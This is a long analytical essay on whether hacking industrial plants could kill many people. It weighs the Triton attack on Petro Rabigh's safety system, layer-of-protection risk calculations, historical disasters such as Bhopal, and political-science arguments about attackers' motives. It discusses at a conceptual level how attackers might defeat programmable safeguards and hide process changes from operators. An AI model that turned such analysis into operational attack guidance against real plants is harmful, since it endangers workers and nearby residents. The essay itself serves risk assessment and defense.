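*The Role of Hanlon's Razor in Cybersecurity*, published by ISACA, an association of technology auditors and security professionals, uses Oldsmar to argue against assuming malice when a mistake would explain what happened. This is sensible advice for officials making public statements, but it can be dangerous as a rule for engineers. At Petro Rabigh, the specialists who examined the June shutdown saw what appeared to be a faulty controller and missed an attack. Early reports can be wrong in either direction, and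 an attack mistaken for a malfunction is unlikely to make the news.

### Safeguards or luck?

When the Triton attack became public, Schneider Electric said its safety system had "responded appropriately" by shutting the plant down without harm to the customer or the environment. The company had an interest in saying so, but the engineering supports its account. Designers build safety controllers to stop a process when the controllers themselves malfunction. The model at Petro Rabigh has three processors that run the same program and compare results, so they detect an error in any one of them. Triton caused a fault, and the system went into a safe state. A skeptic can reasonably add that the attackers failed despite having plenty of time and money.

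People who find the case alarming reply that the system detected a fault, not an intruder, and might have detected nothing if the attackers had made no mistake. Investigators told the Times that the attackers had probably fixed the error by the time the article appeared in March 2018. On this view, the plant was lucky that the attackers made a programming mistake, and better programmers would not give the next plant the same warning.

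Both sides are partly right. The attackers' mistake was luck, but good design turned it into a shutdown instead of a hidden weakness. The shutdowns are therefore good evidence that a safety instrumented system can survive clumsy tampering, but almost no evidence of how it would cope with skillful tampering. The reassuring account is weakest on the events of June, when the safety system shut the plant down and people restarted it with the attackers still in its network, giving them another chance.

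The three incidents differ in how much more would have had to go wrong before anyone was hurt. If Oldsmar was an attack, the attacker would still have had to evade the operator and the alarms for more than a day. In the Polish attack of December 2025, the heating plant would first have had to stop running. At Petro Rabigh, the attackers had reached the SIS and probably the ordinary controls, so the remaining obstacles were the plant's mechanical safeguards and the limits of their own knowledge of the plant. Petro Rabigh therefore came closer to a fatal accident than the other two, but nobody can quantify how close without knowing what the attackers knew.

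The attackers' next attempt might have been harder to detect, but moving to another plant would not have been easy. The Times reported that about 18,000 plants used the same kind of safety controller. Even Lewis, who later dismissed cyber catastrophe, told the newspaper that attackers "could very well deploy the same technique here in the United States". Dragos argued that the attack would be harder to spread, because every plant configures its SIS for its own process and attackers would have to redo much of the work. At the second facility, the group reached an SIS workstation but needed almost a year to do it, which gives both views some support.

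## Why is it hard to turn a hacked plant into a disaster?

To kill many people, attackers who break into a plant's computers must also make the equipment do something dangerous, get past the safeguards that would stop it, and release enough energy or poison close to enough people. Most sites don't hold anything that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people at once. These obstacles are much of the reason that the many intrusions so far haven't caused disasters. But some safeguards would protect a plant much less well against a deliberate attack than against an accident.

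### Six conditions

For an attack on the heated tank to cause mass casualties, all six of these conditions would have to hold.

| Condition | At the heated tank |
|---|---|
| Access to OT | Intruders reach the tank's controls from the office network or the internet |
| Control of equipment | They can operate the heater, not just lock the operators out |
| Process comprehension | They know what would make this tank dangerous instead of merely stopping it |
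| Failure of the remaining protection layers | The operator, the SIS and the relief valve all fail to stop the rise in pressure |
| Release of energy or toxic material | The tank ruptures and its contents explode, burn or poison the air |
| People in its path | More than about 50 people are close enough to die or suffer serious injury |

The known attacks fell short of disaster at different points. In July 2026, attackers had access to the PLCs of American water utilities but mostly used it to lock out the owners. In Ukraine, attackers operated the breakers, but opening a breaker releases nothing that could hurt people nearby. Stuxnet's makers understood the centrifuges well enough to wreck them, yet nobody is known to have been in danger.

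These conditions apply only to deaths at or near a plant. A long blackout can kill people without an explosion or a leak.

### From spying to sabotage

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides a serious attack on industrial controls into two stages. "Kill chain" is a military term for the steps leading up to a strike. In the first stage, the attackers research the target, break into its networks, set up a lasting connection and collect information, much as ordinary spies would. In the second, they use that information to design an attack for one particular plant, test it on similar equipment, install it and carry it out.

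Many intruders never go beyond the first stage. Malware called Havex collected information from thousands of industrial sites around the world over at least three years. Assante and Lee found no documented evidence that its operators went on to attack any of them. They cite Stuxnet as an attack that completed both stages. Investigators believed that its makers had gathered data for years, until they knew the controls at Natanz at least as well as the engineers who worked there.

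The second stage is difficult because industrial controls differ from plant to plant, and the attackers need a predictable result. Assante and Lee point out that stopping a process is much easier than making it behave in a chosen way. An intruder can stop a plant by disabling any of several things, and the staff may well shut it down themselves as a precaution. To wreck the plant, the intruder has to keep it running while pushing it toward a particular unsafe state. This fits the record, in which attacks have often led to stoppages but rarely to deliberate damage.

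Testing takes time and may require buying the same equipment that the target uses. Assante and Lee suggest that governments could watch for unusual purchases. The plant's staff are less likely to notice the testing, because the attackers can do most of it on their own computers. The staff's best chance to catch them is therefore during the spying, before anything in the plant has gone wrong.

Assante and Lee are more optimistic about defense than many people who warn of disaster. They think a well-designed industrial network is easier to defend than an office network, because intruders have to get through several layers of systems to reach the machinery. But they add that connecting controls directly to the internet removes much of this advantage, since attackers can then skip the first stage. The attackers at the Norwegian dam in 2025 found control equipment connected this way.

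The two-stage model describes planned attacks, but intruders can also cause damage by accident. Even a spy's search for devices on an industrial network can interrupt communications or make equipment fail. Something similar may have happened at the German steelworks.

### Knowing the plant

The term "process comprehension" comes from a 2017 conference paper by Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*. They wanted to know why people described industrial hacking as both easy and impossible. To find out, they built a small system of tanks, pumps and valves, controlled by the kind of equipment that real utilities use, and worked out what an attacker would have to learn to manipulate it unnoticed.

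They found that no single source of information was enough. The program in a controller might show that an output switches on under certain conditions, but not whether that output is a pump or a valve. Operators' displays, stored data, network traffic and engineering drawings each supplied other details. An attacker would have to collect several of these sources, match them up and understand the result.

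The attacker would also have to hide what was happening. Erasing log files, which can help hide a data theft, would not hide an overflowing tank. The researchers described an attack that would overfill one of their tanks while the local display showed a steady level. But a separate sensor would have kept sending the true level to the remote control center, so an attacker would have had to falsify that reading too.

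Green and colleagues concluded that an attacker without detailed knowledge would probably achieve only "obvious, noticeable, immediately detectable disruption". They also expected most of this knowledge to be of little use at other sites. Two waterworks can differ in size, age, equipment and settings, so an attacker would have to study each one. The exception is a simple attack on a device that the same owner has installed at many sites. The supermarket refrigeration attacks of 2026 seem to be an example.

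The experiment is good evidence of what an attacker needs to know, but not of how long it would take to learn at a real plant. The researchers had chosen and installed the equipment themselves, and a refinery is much more complicated than a few tanks. However, most of the information was on computers that an intruder might reach. Someone with years to work could collect it, and an insider like Vitek Boden, the contractor who released the sewage in Maroochy Shire, might know much of it already.

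Skeptics and their critics sometimes address different parts of the problem. In CIO's *Catastrophic cyber attack on U.S. grid possible, but not likely*, Robert Lee said that a reliable attack on industrial controls is much harder than people think, because it takes engineering as well as hacking. Joe Weiss answered a similar claim by James Andrew Lewis by citing Dillon Beresford, a researcher who hacked a Siemens programmable logic controller in much the way Stuxnet had. Weiss wrote in Control Global that two months before the hack, Beresford had never worked on one. This shows that a talented newcomer can quickly learn to take over a controller. But Beresford didn't need to know how the hack would affect a chemical process connected to the controller, which is the kind of engineering Lee was talking about.

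Attackers who skipped the engineering and simply issued dangerous-looking commands would probably run into the same safeguards that catch operators' mistakes. Operators often issue the wrong command, and the result is usually a spill or a spoiled batch. Wyman (2017), in *Consider the consequences*, recalls an operator who joked that an attacker could hardly do more damage than he and his colleagues had already done by mistake. A group that didn't care which plant it damaged could try many of them, but it would need to find one where several things were already wrong.

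Differences between plants also make it hard to attack many at once. Paul Stockton, a consultant quoted by CIO, wrote that the variety of software and equipment among American utilities makes it much harder to black out the whole grid at once, though he acknowledged that it would also make recovery harder. Lewis also sees the need to hit many water systems simultaneously as an obstacle to catastrophe. Weiss answers that the attacks needn't be simultaneous, and that people would be more afraid if they didn't know when the next one was coming. This obstacle matters mainly for a national emergency, because an attack on one large chemical plant could pass the threshold of 50 casualties.

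### Calculating the chance of an accident

Safety engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate whether a plant has enough safeguards. They estimate how often something will start to go wrong, and multiply that by the chance that each protection layer will fail when needed:

accident frequency = frequency of the initial fault × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × ...

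Suppose the heated tank's controls fail once every ten years and leave the heater on. An alarm sounds, but one time in ten the operator doesn't respond soon enough. The SIS fails to cut off the heat one time in 100, and the relief valve fails to open one time in 100. These are round numbers for illustration.

| Step | Random failures | Attack that defeats everything programmable |
|---|---|---|
| Controls leave the heater on | 0.1 per year | Certain |
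| Alarm and operator fail | 0.1 | 1 |
| SIS fails | 0.01 | 1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Result | 0.000001 per year | 0.01 per attempt |

As a rough estimate, random failures would therefore defeat every layer on any one tank about once in a million years. An industry with 1,000 such tanks could expect an accident about once every 1,000 years.

The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If the operator misses an alarm because he is busy elsewhere, the SIS is no more likely to fail. An attacker breaks this assumption by causing several failures on purpose. Wyman, an Idaho engineer who had helped to assess more than 100 control systems, warned that a single attack could disable the ordinary controls, the alarms and the SIS. O'Brien made the same point to a conference of process-safety engineers in *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks* (2023).

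Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom helped originate the method, also write in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that engineers cannot use LOPA if the layers are not independent, and must turn to more detailed methods. For cyberattacks, the Idaho National Laboratory's *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* (Wright, Everett and colleagues, 2025) recommends the simpler rule of giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach digitally. Engineers should use the ordinary failure rates only for safeguards that the attacker cannot reach.

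The right-hand column of the table applies the strictest form of this rule. The attacker turns the heater on, hides the alarm from the operator and disables the SIS. Only the mechanical relief valve remains, and it fails one time in 100.

The two results can't be compared directly, because one is a yearly rate and the other is the chance of an explosion once attackers have defeated all three programmable layers. The added risk depends on how often attackers get that far. If they did so at this plant once in 10,000 years, the added risk would be 0.0001 × 0.01, or one explosion in a million years. All the random failures together carry the same risk, so even a very rare attack could double the total.

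Nobody knows how often such attacks occur, and we can't estimate it from past equipment failures. Some researchers have proposed a version of LOPA that includes security failures, but Wright and colleagues note that it needs reliable data on how likely cyberattacks are. They advise engineers to ask whether an attack is feasible, without assigning it a probability. The figure of 1 in 100 is useful in this way because it measures how much protection remains once the computers have failed.

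This estimate may be too high for some plants. If the attackers reached the heater and the operator's display but not the SIS, two layers would remain, and the chance of both failing would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000 per attempt. Keeping the SIS separate therefore makes failure 100 times less likely in this example. An operator who couldn't trust the screen might also notice a strange noise or read a mechanical gauge on the tank.

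The figure is too low for other plants. Relief valves need maintenance, and many have a second valve beside them that workers can close. If someone forgets to reopen it, the relief valve is useless. Bridges and colleagues report that, in studies several companies shared, workers had left the second valve closed about 1% to 4% of the time, even where a tag marked it as open. A committee of safety engineers therefore decided that plants with such valves should assume a failure rate of 1 in 10 until an independent audit proves that their workers do better or they install something more reliable. Under that assumption, the attack on the tank would succeed one time in ten.

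Attackers couldn't necessarily improve their odds by attacking the same tank again. If the relief valve worked the first time, it would probably work the second time too, because the one in 100 that fail are mostly blocked, stuck or badly maintained. But if they attacked 100 different tanks, they could expect one to fail on these figures.

The calculation also holds only for the events that the relief valve was designed to handle. Engineers size the valve by estimating how fast the tank could produce vapor in an emergency, and a reaction that produced vapor faster could burst the tank even with the valve wide open. Wright and colleagues write that safety reviews often discard events that would require several independent failures, because they are very unlikely to happen by chance. An attacker could cause the same failures deliberately, so the valve might have to handle an event that its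 designers had ruled out.

### How many people could one plant kill?

A tank doesn't necessarily burst as soon as its relief valve fails. Manufacturers test pressure vessels at 130% or 150% of the pressure at which the relief valve opens, depending on the design rules. Bridges and colleagues expect large leaks above about 200% of the permitted maximum pressure, but no catastrophic rupture until 300% or 400%. If the vessel has corroded or nobody has inspected it properly, its strength is unknown.

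Even a rupture kills many people only if the tank holds enough dangerous material. An attacker can't release more energy or poison than the site contains. A car factory, a bakery or a small pumping station may have machines that could kill a worker, but few such sites have anything that could injure people hundreds of meters away. Most of the attacks in annual counts hit sites where mass casualties were hardly possible, so they are a poor guide to the danger of such an event.

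The number of people nearby matters just as much. In December 2005, gasoline overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. The resulting explosions and fire engulfed 20 large storage tanks and burned for five days. The accident cost about £1 billion, but nobody died, and the 43 injuries were minor. It happened early on a Sunday morning. Bridges and colleagues write that the explosion could have killed a significant number of people on a working day.

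Buncefield also shows that worst-case estimates can be too low. Before the accident, most analysts would have expected spilled gasoline to collect around the tank and burn there, because they did not think it exploded easily in the open. Anyone who used the same analysis to judge the danger of a cyberattack would have underestimated it too.

The Texas City explosion, the same year, released less fuel but caused almost 200 casualties. The 15 workers who died were in or near temporary office trailers that the company had placed close to the equipment. They might have survived if the trailers had been farther away. A refinery accident that harms mainly the people on the site can cause a disaster of about this scale.

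A toxic gas can reach far more people. On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tons of highly poisonous methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and spread through the crowded neighborhoods beside it, exposing hundreds of thousands of people. The state government later put the death toll at 3,787, and other estimates are several times higher.

At Bhopal, water got into a storage tank and started a reaction. The relief system let the gas out, as designed, and the tank did not burst. But the equipment that should have cooled the chemical, neutralized the gas or burned it off was out of service or inadequate. When a chemical is toxic, a relief valve protects the tank, but the people outside depend on the equipment that treats the released gas. Applying the figure of 1 in 100 to a plant that handles toxic chemicals would therefore be a serious mistake.

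The Bhopal disaster, which was not a cyberattack, shows roughly the most physical harm that a single chemical plant near a city can do. Few plants store as much of a chemical that poisonous near as many people. The danger of mass casualties is concentrated in the small share of sites with similar conditions, and owners can reduce it by storing less of the chemical or moving people away.

When engineers calculate risk, they sometimes include the chance that people will be present. Bridges and colleagues reproduce guidance that allows a factor of 0.1 for a remote area where workers spend less than an hour a day. But they warn that estimates below 1 have usually proved wrong in real catastrophes, because people often cause the accident or come to investigate it. In one incident at a shift change, two shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers had gathered to deal with the problem.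 A cyberattack could have the same effect, since the people who know how to fix a machine come to look at it when it behaves strangely. But two shifts of specialists might be only ten or a dozen people, so an explosion that killed all of them would still not reach the threshold of 50.

### Can hackers poison a city's water?

Lewis doubts that a cyberattack could poison a water supply, because the water would dilute the chemicals and treatment plants put limits on the chemicals they use. Writing for CSIS, he adds that poisoning a large river or lake would take more chemicals than most companies keep.

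Weiss replies that "dilution is not the solution", citing the 2014 chemical spill in West Virginia. He says people there had no water for several weeks, even for bathing or cooking. But officials lifted their ban on using tap water in stages within about ten days, though many residents distrusted the water for longer. Several hundred people went to hospitals, mostly with mild complaints such as nausea and rashes, and the spill is not known to have killed anyone.

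It takes far less of most chemicals to make water unfit to drink than to make it deadly, so the spill shows only that dilution can't guarantee usable water.

But Lewis's argument about rivers is less relevant to a hacked treatment plant. The hacker would contaminate water on its way to customers, which has a much smaller volume than a river. Dilution also doesn't help if the plant fails to disinfect the water.

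Lewis's better argument is about how plants control their chemicals. A hacker can't make a pump exceed its maximum flow or deliver more than its supply tank holds. If engineers choose a small enough pump and tank, even the worst command won't make the water deadly. Alarms and laboratory tests add protection, but an attacker might be able to hide an alarm. Mass poisoning is therefore unlikely at a plant with such physical limits, while public safety at a plant without them depends much more on someone noticing the problem in time.

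### Are the safeguards getting weaker?

The most serious objection to this argument is that plants are connecting equipment that used to be separate. In 2015, Assante and Lee warned that putting safety systems on the same network as the ordinary controls greatly reduces an attacker's work and gives defenders fewer chances to catch the attack. Two years later, Wyman cited two other specialists who had found that safety systems and ordinary controls were often connected in some way, including through shared access to a network. The intruders in the Triton attack used such a connection.

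Safety reviews may not detect the change. Wright and colleagues examined six common methods of analyzing hazards and found that all six assumed that safety controls would work and could not be altered. None covered equipment tampered with before delivery. Engineers also tend to do most of these reviews while designing a plant, but many of the risky connections come later, when an owner adds remote maintenance or replaces old equipment.

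In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) used a simulated chemical plant to show that the steps staff take to deal with a malfunction may temporarily give an intruder new openings.

These are good reasons to expect programmable layers to fail together more often, but they are mostly the judgments of experienced engineers. They don't measure how many dangerous plants have connected their safety systems or how fast that number is growing.

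Wyman replies that some safeguards work no matter what caused the emergency. Besides relief valves, they include rupture disks, which are thin plates that burst at a set pressure, and dikes, which are walls that contain spills. Engineers can also protect equipment with simple switches that contain no computer. For example, a pump that loses its supply of liquid may damage itself, but a mechanical pressure switch can turn it off.

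Removing the hazard is better still. Water utilities have used chlorine gas for more than a century, and a leak can poison workers and neighbors. Many are switching to safer disinfectants. Wyman points out that once they switch, they no longer have to worry about a hacker releasing the gas, though he doubts that a hacker could.

Mechanical switches can be more expensive to install and are harder to modify. Independent gauges and manual valves give operators more work and need maintenance. Wyman therefore recommends these safeguards where a risk assessment justifies the expense, and doesn't suggest that industry give up digital controls.

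Owners also face pressure to have fewer safeguards of every kind. Bridges and colleagues believe that companies tend to overestimate the risk of accidents and waste money on safety systems they don't need. They may be right about random failures, but an owner who follows their advice should consider which layers would survive an attack before removing any. Some plants use a programmable shutdown system where a relief valve would be impractical. If the heated tank had one instead of its valve, random failures might still be estimated to cause only one accident in a million years. But if an attacker defeated every programmable layer, the only safeguard left would be the strength of the tank.

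## Do capable attackers lack a reason to kill?

In peacetime, the governments best able to turn a hacked plant into a disaster have had little to gain and a lot to lose from doing so. Criminals want payment, and terrorists have found bombs cheaper. These motives probably explain much of the record of attacks that engineering alone does not. They are less reassuring about a war between major powers, and an attacker could still kill people through accident or indifference.

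### War, sabotage and killing

In his 2012 article "Cyber War Will Not Take Place", Thomas Rid, a political scientist at King's College London, argued that an act of war must have a political motive, serve as a means to an end and be at least potentially lethal. No cyberattack had met all three conditions, and Rid did not expect one to. He classed attacks meant to break things as sabotage.

Much of the argument is about what to call an attack, although the title sounds like a forecast that hackers won't kill anyone. If an angry employee blew up a chemical plant and killed 200 people, the lack of a political motive would mean it wasn't war, but it would still be a mass-casualty attack.

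John Stone's *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2012) disputed the definition, arguing that war requires physical force but not killing. His example is the two American bombing raids in 1943 on Schweinfurt, the Bavarian town that made almost all of Germany's ball bearings. The planners wanted to destroy the factories. They foresaw deaths on the ground but weren't trying to cause them, and Stone thinks it unrealistic to deny that the raids were acts of war. A cyberattack that only broke things could therefore be an act of war too, although he concedes that cyberwar may never happen.

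The same example shows that an attacker who wants only to stop a factory's output can still cause mass casualties. The two raids killed 203 and 276 people on the ground. Even if capable attackers have no wish to kill, they also have to avoid plants where breaking the equipment would kill people.

### What would an attacker gain?

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that the ability to hurt people is a poor predictor of violence. Any driver waiting at an intersection could run over the pedestrians in front of the car, but they cross without worrying because drivers have no reason to do it. In his view, people who warn of cyberwar explain what an attacker could do but not what the attacker would gain.

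Governments use force either to pressure an enemy into changing its behavior or to take what they want directly. Gartzke thinks cyberattacks are usually a poor way to do either. To extract concessions by threatening the American power grid, a government would have to convince American leaders that it could shut the grid down. But evidence strong enough to convince them would also help them find and fix the weakness. He calls such capabilities "use and lose". By contrast, other countries knew about stealth aircraft and still could not easily counter them.

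The attacker could also strike without making a threat first. Gartzke expects most of the damage from a cyberattack to be temporary. He imagines Japan attacking Pearl Harbor with bombs that disabled ships for only hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would have started a war without weakening its enemy for long, and would almost certainly have preferred not to attack. By this reasoning, a cyberattack is worthwhile mainly for a country that can follow it with conventional force before the victim recovers.

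Gartzke therefore expects cyberattacks to help countries that are already strong. He predicts that there will be no cyber Pearl Harbor, but allows that a foreign power might attempt one if it decided that it could "stand toe-to-toe with conventional U.S. military power".

His argument is more convincing about blackouts than about explosions. He was writing about power grids, airports and communications, which engineers can usually restore. An explosion can do lasting harm by killing people or wrecking a refinery that might take years to rebuild. A government that wanted to punish an enemy by killing civilians would not care how quickly engineers could restore the power. But it would still have to consider what the killing would lead to, which in peacetime would most likely be a war.

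The argument also depends on attackers judging their own interests well. They sometimes don't, as Pearl Harbor shows. Japanese commanders overestimated the damage they could do and underestimated how strongly the American public would react. Gartzke himself describes the attack as a prodigious failure that set Japan on the path to defeat.

### The price of secrecy

Jon Lindsay, another political scientist, drew similar conclusions from a single case in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He argued that cyber sabotage is complicated enough to favor strong states over weak ones. He also argued that it appeals most to attackers when deterrence is working, because fear of open war then makes a hidden attack preferable to a bombing raid.

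In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), Lindsay and Kello debated what Stuxnet had proved. Lindsay cited reports that George W. Bush's administration had authorized $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear program. That money was for several projects and did not include the expertise that American and Israeli agencies already had, so it was not the cost of Stuxnet alone. Still, it suggests that the attack was beyond the means of most groups.

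Lindsay thinks the attackers chose gradual damage over a catastrophic breakdown because they feared discovery, since the operation could only work in secret. They were this careful even though Iran had neglected basic precautions such as replacing default passwords.

But Stuxnet's creators needed lasting secrecy because they wanted the machines to keep failing for months. A saboteur who wants a single explosion has to stay hidden only until it happens, unless they also plan to deny responsibility afterward. The restraint of Stuxnet's creators is therefore weak evidence about how attackers would behave if they wanted to kill people and didn't mind being blamed.

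Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), gives a more general reason why secret attacks tend to achieve less than attackers hope. He compares hacking to traditional subversion, in which spies infiltrate an institution and use it against its own country. Hackers likewise use the victim's own systems against the victim, which in theory is cheaper and less risky than war. But they have to find a way in, learn how the system works and avoid discovery, and this makes their attacks slower, weaker or harder to control.

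Maschmeyer argues that increasing the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation tends to reduce the other two. Speed is how long the operation takes to have an effect. Intensity is how severely it harms each target and how many targets it hits. Control is how well the attacker can direct the hacked system and what happens as a result. He tested the idea on five major disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and concluded that these trade-offs had kept the attacks from achieving much strategically.

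In the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, for example, the attackers controlled the breakers precisely, but they needed months of preparation, and the power was back within six hours. NotPetya, destructive malware that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017, did far more damage. It spread by itself to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, and cost them perhaps $10 billion. But the attackers could not control where it spread, and it also reached companies in Russia.

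A government planning a deadly cyberattack as part of a war would have to strike on a chosen day, do severe harm and avoid killing the wrong people. Someone who doesn't care when the attack happens or who dies in it faces a much easier task. The trade-off among these three aims therefore restrains careful governments more than indiscriminate killers, who so far have mostly lacked the skill to carry out such an attack.

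Other researchers doubt the limits are so firm. Healey (2022) objected that the theory ignores several key factors when it concludes that cyber operations have little use. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, attributes the slowness of US Cyber Command to its being organized for patient intelligence work, not to the technology. If so, a force organized differently could move faster without losing as much intensity or control. An attacker can also preposition, doing the slow work years before a crisis.

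Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. If so, they should be least useful in wartime.

### Fear of retaliation

James Andrew Lewis, writing for CSIS, puts more weight on attackers' fear of retaliation. He thinks potential attackers can't be sure the United States would fail to identify them. They accept that risk when they spy or carry out lesser attacks, but not when causing a catastrophe that could bring massive retaliation. He says Russia and China want to harm American interests without crossing the threshold for a use of force.

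This restraint works only if the victim can hit back hard, so it protects the United States better than a small country without powerful allies. The victim also has to know who attacked it. FireEye took ten months after disclosing Triton to publicly link the attack to a Moscow institute, and early suspicion had fallen on Iran. A government might conclude from this delay that it could get away with a deadly attack, but it might equally worry that an angry victim would retaliate sooner. Iran also had reason to worry about being punished for something Russia had done.

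Lewis also argues that modern economies are harder to cripple than they look. The Strategic Bombing Survey, an official American study of the effects of bombing in the Second World War, found that resistance hardened and factories resumed production. Planners before the war had expected bombing to destroy civilian morale and industrial production. Killing civilians with a cyberattack would probably not force their government to give in either.

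That is a good reason for a government not to try, but it deters only a government that believes it. The wartime planners did not believe it, and Allied bombing killed at least 300,000 German civilians. The survey is therefore better evidence that a country can survive a terrible attack than that nobody will carry one out.

### Criminals, terrorists and hacktivists

Some criminals are highly skilled, but Lewis points out that physical destruction earns them almost nothing. He finds it mysterious that the best of them, who mostly speak Russian, have not worked as mercenaries for someone who wants destruction. He suggests that the Russian government may have forbidden it, or that the criminals are being careful.

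A gang could extort money by threatening to wreck a plant, and it might have to wreck one first to be believed. But killing people would draw far more police attention, and gangs can already make money by locking office computers. The criminals who attacked Düsseldorf's hospital in 2020 handed over the decryption key when police told them what they had done. Still, criminals' lack of intent to kill is only partial protection. Ransomware attacks have probably killed dozens of hospital patients unintentionally, and a gang that got into a plant's controls by accident could be just as careless.

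Terrorists may well want mass deaths, so the argument that they won't use cyberattacks to kill depends on whether they have better ways to do it. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at Georgetown University, told Congress in 2000 that terrorists might find cyberattacks hard to control and, unless people were hurt, less dramatic than bombs. She cited a Naval Postgraduate School study estimating that a group starting from scratch would need six to ten years before it could carry out coordinated attacks that cause mass disruption. Maura Conway of Dublin City University later judged car bombs cheaper, simpler, more destructive and more likely to attract media attention than cyberterrorism. She also noted that the public might mistake a cyberattack for an accident.

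Gartzke argues that terrorists are too weak to get what they want by force, so they rely on terror to magnify the effect of limited violence. He says a power cut or a locked bank account makes people angry or resigned, but not terrified.

Pictures of a burning chemical plant and its victims would terrify people, so this point applies only to disruption. The argument about comparative costs is harder to answer, but terrorists don't always choose the easiest weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent years and a lot of money on chemical and biological weapons. In 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. A group with similar money and fascination with technology might choose hacking even if a truck bomb made more sense.

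Hacktivists want publicity, and some also want to cause physical harm. They usually attack equipment left open to the internet and often know little about the process it controls, so they may do more damage than they intend. In December 2025 American prosecutors alleged that a pro-Russian group had attacked a Los Angeles meat plant the year before, spoiling thousands of pounds of meat and causing a leak of ammonia, a toxic gas used in refrigeration.

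The prosecutors also alleged that Russian military intelligence had founded and funded the group. If so, the usual division between capable governments and unskilled hacktivists is less reassuring, because a government could give volunteers better tools, let them choose the targets and deny responsibility for any deaths.

### Kello's reply

Lucas Kello argued in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013) that scholars of war had neglected cyberattacks because much of the harm falls between war and peace. Lindsay objected that many everyday objects can hurt people but rarely do. He wrote that the September 11 hijackers used box cutters, but that explaining why they attacked does not require a theory of box-cutter warfare.

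Kello thought this was a bad analogy because airliners, not box cutters, killed most of the victims. He also replied to skeptics who ask where all the catastrophic cyberattacks are: "Where are all the nuclear attacks?" Their absence doesn't show that nuclear weapons are harmless, and fear of retaliation could be holding back cyberattacks in the same way.

Kello is right that either restraint or inability could explain the lack of mass-casualty cyberattacks. But the comparison with nuclear weapons overstates hackers' proven ability. Two destroyed cities and many tests had proved what a nuclear bomb could do, whereas nobody has shown that a cyberattack on a plant can kill even 50 people. Kello also wrote that physical catastrophe, though the gravest concern, "may be the least probable danger".

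He was more worried about an unplanned crisis. A government might discover foreign spies in its power grid and mistake them for the first stage of an attack. Private hackers might also start a confrontation that governments could not control. Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defense clause in 2007, when cyberattacks overwhelmed Estonian websites. Lewis answers that accidental escalation has never happened, which suggests to him that advanced states have their cyber operations under control.

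If Kello's fear came true, ordinary weapons would probably cause most of the deaths once the fighting started. So his argument is a better reason to worry that hacking could lead to war than that it could blow up a refinery.

### What attackers have done in wartime

A government at war has less reason to hold back, so its behavior in peacetime may be a poor guide to what it will do in war. The war in Ukraine is the best test of this objection. Russia had blacked out parts of the country with cyberattacks before its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and since then it has repeatedly shown it is willing to kill Ukrainian civilians.

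About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. The United States, Britain and the European Union publicly blamed Russia. In April 2022, Ukrainian officials and the Slovak security firm ESET reported an attempt to cut power with a new version of the Industroyer malware. The officials said they had stopped the attack. The American security firm Mandiant later found that Russian military hackers had tripped breakers at a Ukrainian substation on October 10, 2022, causing a blackout during a wave of missile strikes across the country.

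Perhaps the most dangerous attack came in January 2024 in the western city of Lviv. Malware interfered with heating controllers, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, which analyzed the malware, did not say who was responsible. No deaths from this or the other attacks have been publicly confirmed, although deaths from the cold would be hard to trace.

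Reluctance to kill can't explain that record, because Russian missiles killed about 20 people on October 10, 2022, the day of the blackout that Mandiant investigated. Fear of starting a war can't explain it either, because Russia was already at war with Ukraine. The missiles could destroy equipment that a hacker could only switch off, and they didn't require months inside a network. The evidence fits Gartzke's view that hacking is a poor substitute for conventional weapons, and Maschmeyer's claim that hacking becomes less attractive as goals become more urgent. Ukraine's defenders also deserve some of the credit, because they had eight years of practice and plenty of foreign help.

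However, a war between the United States and China could be different. Russia can hit almost any Ukrainian power station with a missile, but China could not do the same to an American one without a serious risk of nuclear war, so it would have fewer alternatives to a cyberattack. The Ukrainian record is therefore much weaker evidence of what a country would do if it couldn't easily bomb its enemy.

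The United States has apparently used cyberattacks to support conventional force. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Unnamed officials later told reporters that a cyber operation had kept Iran's air defenses from firing at the aircraft. The Pentagon acknowledged that Cyber Command had supported the mission but did not publicly explain how. If the officials' account is accurate, the cyber operation briefly protected the aircraft, whose bombs did the damage.

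The Caracas case is more disputed. On January 3, 2026, much of the city lost power while American forces were seizing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said American expertise had turned off the lights, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said Cyber Command had taken part in the operation. Unnamed officials later told reporters that a cyberattack had cut the power. Venezuelan officials said American weapons had damaged electrical substations, and both accounts could be partly true. The blackout and Cyber Command's involvement are well established, but the claim that hacking caused the blackout still rests mainly on American statements, without published technical evidence. The raid killed dozens of people, but no public evidence links any of those deaths to the blackout.

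Lewis wrote for CSIS in 2020 that Iran might become able to cause major damage through cyberattacks, but would do so only after deciding on a major armed conflict with the United States. That prediction has been tested since February 28, 2026, when American and Israeli forces began a large bombing campaign against Iran. In March, a pro-Iranian group claimed a destructive attack on the office computers of Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. Investigators suspected that the July attacks on American water systems were linked to Iran.

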